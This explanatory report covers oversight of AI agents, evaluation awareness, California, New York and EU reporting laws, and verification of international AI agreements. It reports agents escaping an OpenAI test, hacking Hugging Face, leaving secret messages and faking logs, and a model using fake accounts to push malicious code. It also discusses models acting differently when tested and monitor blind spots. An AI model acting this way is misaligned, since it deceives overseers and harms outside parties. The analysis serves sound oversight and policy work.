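Suppose Larkfield's monitors flag 95% of problems, its filters and reviewers deal properly with 80% of those, and people notice 2% of the problems the monitors miss. Then 24% of all problems get through. If the monitors flagged 99% of problems, that figure would fall only to 21%. If the filters and reviewers instead dealt properly with 95% of flagged problems, it would fall to under 10%. A company could therefore publish excellent test results for its monitors and still let many problems through because it mishandles the ones they flag.

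Companies have let outsiders test their monitors. Apollo Research, for example, has planted problems of varying severity in real records of agents' work to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its summaries and human reviews, and OpenAI listed standards for its reviewers as future work.

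The companies also have a reason to involve people less. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same session could finish in about a fifth of the time.

### What Apollo wants companies to report

Pistillo and colleagues propose seven measures and want a US government body to develop them into a reporting standard. The leading companies have published parts of some of these measures.

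| Proposed measure | What companies have published |
|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people | Tests of the monitors, but not of the people |
| Time from an agent's action to a fix | Anthropic: reviews almost always happen within a week. OpenAI: timings for one incident |
| How autonomously AI works on each type of task, and where it leads a whole line of research | Anthropic: company-wide shares. OpenAI: success rates by type of task |
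| Resources that agents can use for experiments without approval, especially compute | No figure in the report |
| Decisions that only people may make | Anthropic: considering such a list, but has not named the decisions |
| Share of planted bad proposals that people reject | No figure in the report |
| Cases in which an AI made a decision reserved for people | No figure in the report |

In the incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after the review had begun. A company that reported only how quickly reviews begin would hide this delay, perhaps without meaning to.

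The report also warns that a wave of flags could overwhelm reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. But this assumes that a person must review every flag. In an ordinary week Anthropic's filters pass on only one flag in 2,000, and at that rate 5,000 extra flags would give reviewers two or three more transcripts. Reviewers could still be overwhelmed if most of the flags were serious, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

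Planting flaws to test reviewers is well established. The US Transportation Security Administration shows airport screeners images of fake weapons on their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. The report acknowledges that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

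The measure of rejected proposals responds to a worry that people may simply approve what AI recommends. In 86% of cases in a recent trial that the report cites, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. An executive could satisfy a rule requiring human approval by signing off on every training run, so a company that reported only the number of approvals would reveal little about whether people or AI were making the decisions.

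Apollo runs tests like these for AI companies, so it would probably get more work if governments required them, but the measures are still sensible. Most would show how well a company supervises its agents without revealing how to train better ones, though disclosing how much compute the agents can use freely might hint at the company's research plans.

### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot from a single series of numbers. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

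A model reads the text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss for that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 80% the loss would be 0.22.

Loss normally falls more slowly as models improve. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that a better model could avoid. If that fraction is 20% and avoidable loss starts at 1, the first increase cuts it by 0.2 and the second by 0.16.

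METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* used OpenAI's record to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The calculation did not require eleven weeks in OpenAI's offices, and others could repeat it.

The figure is not comparable with METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast. A model that predicts code better is usually more capable, but lower loss doesn't translate into new abilities at a fixed rate. Outsiders also can't tell from the record why loss fell faster. OpenAI might have found better methods or better data, or increased its compute much more quickly than before. Outsiders also have to trust the measurements, because they have neither the models nor the private code.

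Still, this sort of disclosure comes close to what someone worried about both secrecy and racing might want, because it revealed that progress had sped up without revealing how. But it may have encouraged rivals to hurry, particularly since OpenAI added that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI also chose what to measure and when to publish it. Because the disclosure was voluntary, the company could end the series if the next results were embarrassing or valuable to a competitor.

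### Scores for openness

Transparency indices are meant to compare companies on the same questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave IBM the highest score, 95 out of 100, and gave xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each. The average was 40. IBM doesn't build the most capable models, so people concerned with transformative AI have less need to know about it than about the companies that do.

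The range of scores suggests that a company can answer most of the index's questions and stay in business, which weakens the excuse that disclosure is impossible. But IBM has fewer secrets about frontier models to protect, so its example is less convincing on compute and training methods. The index also concerns companies' flagship models, so a developer could score 100 without mentioning a stronger model that it uses only internally.

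Other researchers have graded companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from across the twelve would have scored 52%.

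Such scores measure what a company promises in writing. A company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or it may ignore the framework. Companies can also rewrite their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Nathan Calvin's complaints that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and had added a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Published frameworks let critics notice such changes, but someone has to look inside the company to find out whether it keeps the promises that remain.

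### Models that suspect a test

Even evaluators with full access may learn less than they hope, because AI models can often recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results may not indicate how it will behave in ordinary use. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

A disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute illustrates the difficulty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts during one of the institute's evaluations to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. The organisations disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better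 because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. If training was the reason, the newer models should also be safer in ordinary use, but they may not be if the reason was that they detected the evaluation.

Looking at how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test could settle this, but such cases are becoming rare. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

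A hypothetical model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If an evaluator runs 500 tests and the model suspects none of them, she should expect to see it misbehave about 25 times. If it suspects 96% of them, only 20 tests can reveal the problem, and there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that she sees no misbehaviour.

A model that considers that it might be in a test won't necessarily behave differently, so the 96% figure doesn't imply that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. But a model might also suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning, in which case evaluators would underestimate the problem.

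There is some direct evidence that standard tests can fail. Pistillo and colleagues report that alignment evaluations recently could not distinguish models in normal use from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". Running an evaluation on a model known to be misaligned is a good way to find out how far to trust the evaluation, and an evaluator could ask for this check before relying on a company's results.

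Evaluators inside a company can also study records of the model's real work. A model has less reason to suspect a test during real work, although it may not always be able to tell the two apart. If it is unsure, it might behave well during real work too, but perhaps only while it remains unsure. There are far too many records for people to read, so evaluators would have to rely on AI to select the important ones. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

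## Whether laws and government reviews produce usable information

Most of what outsiders learned about the leading AI companies in 2026 came from voluntary disclosures, but laws can make disclosure mandatory. California passed such a law, SB 53, in 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. SB 53 came into force in January 2026. That summer, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company, but a state official said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

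### Three sets of rules

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York used the same definitions in its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The provisions described below come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

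The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same | Generally, developers of models above 10^25 operations |
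| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Summaries, where necessary |
| What officials get | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The full framework and a report on each model |
| Which officials | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
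| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal deployment | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Partly, but the main report is due when a model goes on the market |
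| Who checks | No routine inspection | No routine inspection, but the office can add reporting rules | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on catastrophic risks | No provisions of its own | The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act |

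For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $1.5 billion in the EU. Both states reserve their fines for large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report when it releases the model, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

### Promises that companies write themselves

Each large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In California, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. But the company decides what to promise on each subject, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

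A company can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. SB 53 requires only that a company publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which at least gives critics a stated reason to dispute.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This resembles how METR told readers what Anthropic had removed from its assessment, except that here the company describes its own redactions. An investigator could later demand the original, but no official routinely compares the two versions.

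The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. The group said enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General, and quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

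The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made developers legally liable for breaking their frameworks and set minimum requirements that apply even to companies that would rather publish nothing. It also created two confidential channels for reporting to the state, one for incidents and one for internal use of models. Officials could learn things from these reports that no company had been publishing.

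### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to test how well they could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

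Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it injures or kills someone. A catastrophe also counts, but it must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

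One category in the definition requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena assessed the incident against these conditions in July. They thought it arguably fell outside the test, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking and was not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. They could not tell from public reports whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to satisfy, because the incident did not come close to causing mass injury.

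In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported from an investigation at OpenAI that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings make the case for deception much stronger, but they emerged more than two weeks after Snow's statement, and only because OpenAI had let investigators in.

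The sequence of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. A company must report an incident only after establishing that it is serious, but officials may need the report to judge its seriousness. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a sensible reason to exclude a stolen laptop, but a poor one to exclude an incident in which hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company.

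Officials would not have learned much from a report anyway. An SB 53 report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions this leaves open, such as how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how the agents had been prompted, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen warning signs earlier.

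OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but it limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when". California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation that might answer it.

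SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face hack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. A yearly audit could easily have missed activity that began in May, so the stronger argument for the bill is probably the one a former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local, that it would have put state policy about two years ahead.

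Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising events, security failures, and signs that a model has advanced abilities in biology or hacking, even if no one has been harmed. A wider definition of an incident would bring in more trivial reports. They think this is acceptable as long as each report is short, and they would let companies send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency. Regulators would also need powers to investigate and to adjust the definition. New York's new office can write additional reporting rules, including rules for information after an incident, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

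### What reached officials in the first year

Anyone can read the companies' frameworks and model reports online, but any incident reports and internal-use summaries they send to Cal OES are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES does not have to publish its first annual anonymised totals until January 2027, so the public does not yet know whether it has received any incident reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

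Next year's publication will cover only incidents. It does not have to include anything from the internal-use summaries, even anonymized, although those summaries are the only regular reports that companies must make about their unreleased models.

Few officials will read those summaries, because Cal OES may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. A separate provision lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention the summaries. New York's office may pass on both incident reports and summaries. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that states would restrict sharing, since a state agency that learned of a surprising advance in automated research would often have neither the expertise nor the authority to respond. Cal OES explains the duty to file summaries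 on *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page of an office that works mainly on cybersecurity.

The restriction protects secrets, but California could brief a few cleared legislators or send the summaries to federal specialists who already test frontier models.

SB 53 also has a loophole. It requires companies to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to send. Its framework must describe how it assesses such risks, which makes it awkward to stop assessing them altogether, but the company still decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties without a minimum standard encourage companies to skip assessments or do them badly.

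Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. They see the law as a way out of a dilemma in which early rules may be the wrong ones and late rules may leave people unprotected. It lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which can inform better rules later. They call the law a critical first step, but think California must also get enough information about serious incidents, develop more capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

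They wrote more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, and they still treat some basic questions as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should identify the important incident reports. The evidence the law was supposed to generate has barely begun to reach anyone who could use it to write new rules.

A shortage of qualified staff may slow this further. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state competes with the companies that write these reports for the few people who can interpret them, and the companies can pay more.

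### What an employee can safely report

Employees may know things that their company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows in court that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

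Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its directors and officers, except any the employee has accused.

These protections are strong but cover only a small group of employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

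Suppose an engineer who writes training code at Larkfield, the invented company, discovers that someone has switched off monitoring of the unannounced model. SB 53's new whistleblower protections don't cover her because managing risk isn't part of her job. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. That law would help her if Larkfield had promised in its framework to keep the monitoring on, because breaking that promise violates SB 53. If the framework didn't mention monitoring, she might be reporting a serious danger that broke no law, and Larkfield could more easily punish her for reporting it. A vague framework therefore reduces both the company's liability and its employees' protection.

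SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover evaluators who work in a company's offices but for another organisation, because they are not the company's employees. Nor do they cover anyone who goes to a journalist. Under New York's RAISE Act, whistleblowers have only the protection of the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in that it also protects contractors who report breaches of the AI Act.

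### Stronger rules for California

After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

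Under these recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set minimum safety standards. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as at release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

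The power to order a shutdown is of little use unless officials hear about the emergency. By Cal OES's reading, OpenAI could have kept quiet about its escaped agents in July, and the state would have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack. The wider reporting rules would therefore have to come before the shutdown power, or at least at the same time.

The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The two laws could eventually supply the routine checks that SB 53 lacks, if there are enough qualified auditors.

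### A federal review with unpublished rules

The US government has an arrangement for examining powerful models before release, under an order President Trump signed in June 2026. Officials finished a voluntary framework for these reviews on 1 August but did not publish it. They showed it to selected technology companies that month, and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the rules. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the rules require. A company that knows what reviewers look for can run the right tests early and plan its release date around the review, while a competitor that doesn't know may have to redo months of work.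 Only people who have read the rules can say how large this advantage is, because it depends on how demanding the rules are.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the secret US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages of records but redacted nearly everything of substance. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that regulating in secret invites corruption, abuse of power, and mistakes that openness would have prevented.

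Governments have good reasons to hide parts of a safety review. Developers can tune a model to test questions they have seen, and a foreign spy service would like to know which dangers American reviewers overlook. Concern about tuning can't justify hiding anything that officials have already shown to the large developers, because those are the companies whose models they review. Concern about spying could justify withholding some technical details from the public, but it is much harder to see how it could justify withholding basic facts such as which models need a review, who decides, how long it takes and whether a company can appeal.

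Those facts matter because outsiders are supposed to be able to rely on a review. If the government lets a company release a model, the public cannot tell whether the model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one, or came from a company with allies in the White House. Officials could also delay a model for political reasons and call it a safety decision. The problem is milder with SB 53's confidential reports, because anyone can read the law that governs them and check an official's interpretation against it, as Arnold and Llerena did.

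### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

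The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards for the controls. Choosing early may be reasonable, because auditors need time to learn a company's systems, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on what was mostly a single question. But a company could pick an auditor in December whose expertise turns out not to match the standards, or one it expects to be undemanding. With six companies hiring at once from a small field, some may have little choice of auditor.

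How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors can publish and whether the companies can veto it. An auditor who reports only to a company's managers might still make its models safer, but voters and legislators would know no more than before.

### Government testers who need permission

In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Ruberry (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The British government would then have to rely on American reviews without knowing the rules behind them.

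The refusal did not last, and by December the institute had tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But the institute could not have forced Anthropic to hand over either model. A government that plans its defences around such tests needs to know that it will get the next model too, especially if that model is the first with some dangerous ability.

The EU has more formal power. The AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. These powers do not help much with models that companies keep for internal use, as OpenAI did with one of the two models. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows European officials to share confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements. American officials might then learn about an American company from European officials.

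### Proposals for a federal law

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states around published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A federal law could replace the state laws with a single standard, which might be stronger or weaker than theirs.

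In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported the proposal while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers. If adopted, the requirement could make the companies' figures comparable, which they are not now.

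Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to prove something about a system that its developer understands far better than they do. They could do that only if they already had good information, and evidence of a danger often becomes clear around the time it is too late to go to court. However, a court hearing would protect companies from the unexplained political decisions that secret reviews make possible. Evaluators would not need a licence, which would help more of them start work quickly but make it easier for a company to hire a weak one.

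The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The exact wording matters for the information that states have only just begun to collect, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. New York's office does not have to publish its first annual report until January 2028, and by then Congress could have ended the reporting it is supposed to summarise.

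## Whether rival states could check each other's AI projects

California can require reports from a developer in San Francisco but cannot inspect a data centre in Shanghai. A government that makes its own companies slow down will want to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of AI races, restraint often depends on how quickly each side would notice the other cheating. States have tried many times to set up this kind of checking for weapons and have mostly failed.

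### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both better off. Fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state can prove its honesty by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors also see other things, and someone who checks a base for banned weapons may learn how to attack it.

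In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can pay *k* to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. Success gains it *G*, compared with what it would get as punishment. The deal saves the two sides *S*, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Monitors catch an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Ignoring the small discount between one period and the next, the first state complies if

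*S* × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the weapon works or if the monitors catch the attempt. Suppose *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitors need at least a 33% chance of catching it. If the chance of success rises to 15%, they need at least a 59% chance.

Access also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal. If that limit were 50% in this example, the two states could make a deal when attempts succeed 10% of the time, but not when they succeed 15% of the time. AI that speeds up its own development could push states past the limit, because a state that cheated would need less time to get ahead.

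States can limit weapons without inspections when spies and satellites show them enough to check compliance. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They could not agree to limit aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that these would reveal how low its stocks of war material were.

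In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but to prove it he would have had to open his palaces and the security office that protected him to inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. When he obstructed inspections, American officials took it as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

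In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Both sides had too many secrets to accept inspections anywhere at any time, so the United States proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Many researchers would like to build something similar for AI chips.

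### How AI compares with missiles

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI. It draws on later work in which two features of a technology matter most: how easily inspectors can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, and how closely the technology is connected to other secrets. AI poses problems on both counts. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model, and in either case the chips may hold its most valuable files.

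The paper concludes that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general but more likely to succeed for superintelligence, where states could cooperate even if the trade-off remained awkward. One possible reason, based on Coe and Vaynman's formula, is that a government that feared its own superintelligence almost as much as its rival's would gain less from cheating, so *G* would be smaller and lighter monitoring would be enough. A government that expected to control its superintelligence would need much closer monitoring.

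In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) similarly expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they would have to examine a military drone itself to check its software.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that the right preparations could reduce the difficulties of checking data centres to ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. States might have to disclose where their data centres are, which could help an attacker. Their other worries about spies and saboteurs would largely disappear if engineers could build a secure way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. The paper also notes that the superpowers used inspections on intermediate-range missiles before risking them on long-range ones.

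States could begin by monitoring only civilian data centres, much as the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases. For AI, exempting military bases would be more dangerous if one could house enough chips to train a frontier model.

### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

Rival states could monitor chips more easily than algorithms, which a researcher can memorise and take abroad. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that only a handful of suppliers make the specialised memory and lithography machines that chip factories need. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count nearly all new advanced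 chips.

Chips also need a lot of electricity. One Nvidia H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can see the buildings and power lines at a site that size. But a site with 10,000 needs only about 14 megawatts, which a large factory might use.

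Inspectors could trace chips already sold through manufacturers' and customers' records. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo estimated that around 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. He expected verification hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars initially and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

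### What inspectors would do

Barnett works at MIRI and bases his plan on a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce that limit, states would take roughly these steps:

1. Each state locates the AI chips on its territory, and its rivals check that it has not left out a significant number.
2. It moves every cluster above a certain size into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
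3. Inspectors track the output of chip factories, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
4. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training or tampers with them.

The states would also restrict research that weakens the limit, such as work on training a model across many small sites. They would still let people use existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

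The fourth step is the hardest technically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check that a data centre ran what its owner declared. They would rerun selected parts of the work on computers that both sides trust, much as in MIRI's scheme for checking models' answers. They would also estimate the site's total computing from a physical measurement, such as power use, and check whether the declared work adds up to that total.

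Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has 50,000 chips in one building, and power meters show that they ran at full speed for 30 days. That is 36 million chip-hours. If Larkfield's declared work accounts for only 30 million, the missing 6 million is equivalent to more than 8,000 chips running all month. Larkfield would have to explain what those chips were doing.

A state could try to hide a forbidden AI run by declaring fake work that uses the same amount of power. Inspectors would then need tests that detect code and data designed to fool them, and Baker and colleagues list such tests among the unsolved problems. Running the same AI model twice can also give slightly different results, so inspectors need a way to tell ordinary variation from fraud.

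Distinguishing training from inference, the running of a trained model, might require less detail. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' requests on its own. Devices on the cables between chips could detect this difference. But developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, and those attempts are inference. Monitoring only traffic patterns might therefore miss some of this training.

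Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence:

| Method | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record what each chip does | A chip's supplier could build in a hidden flaw |
| Taps on the network | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
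| Power meters and other sensors | Reveal computing that nobody declared | Owners might fake work that matches the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| Spying | Find sites and projects that a state conceals | Others cannot easily check the findings |

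States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. They also warn that monitoring could expose secrets and concentrate power, so they would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

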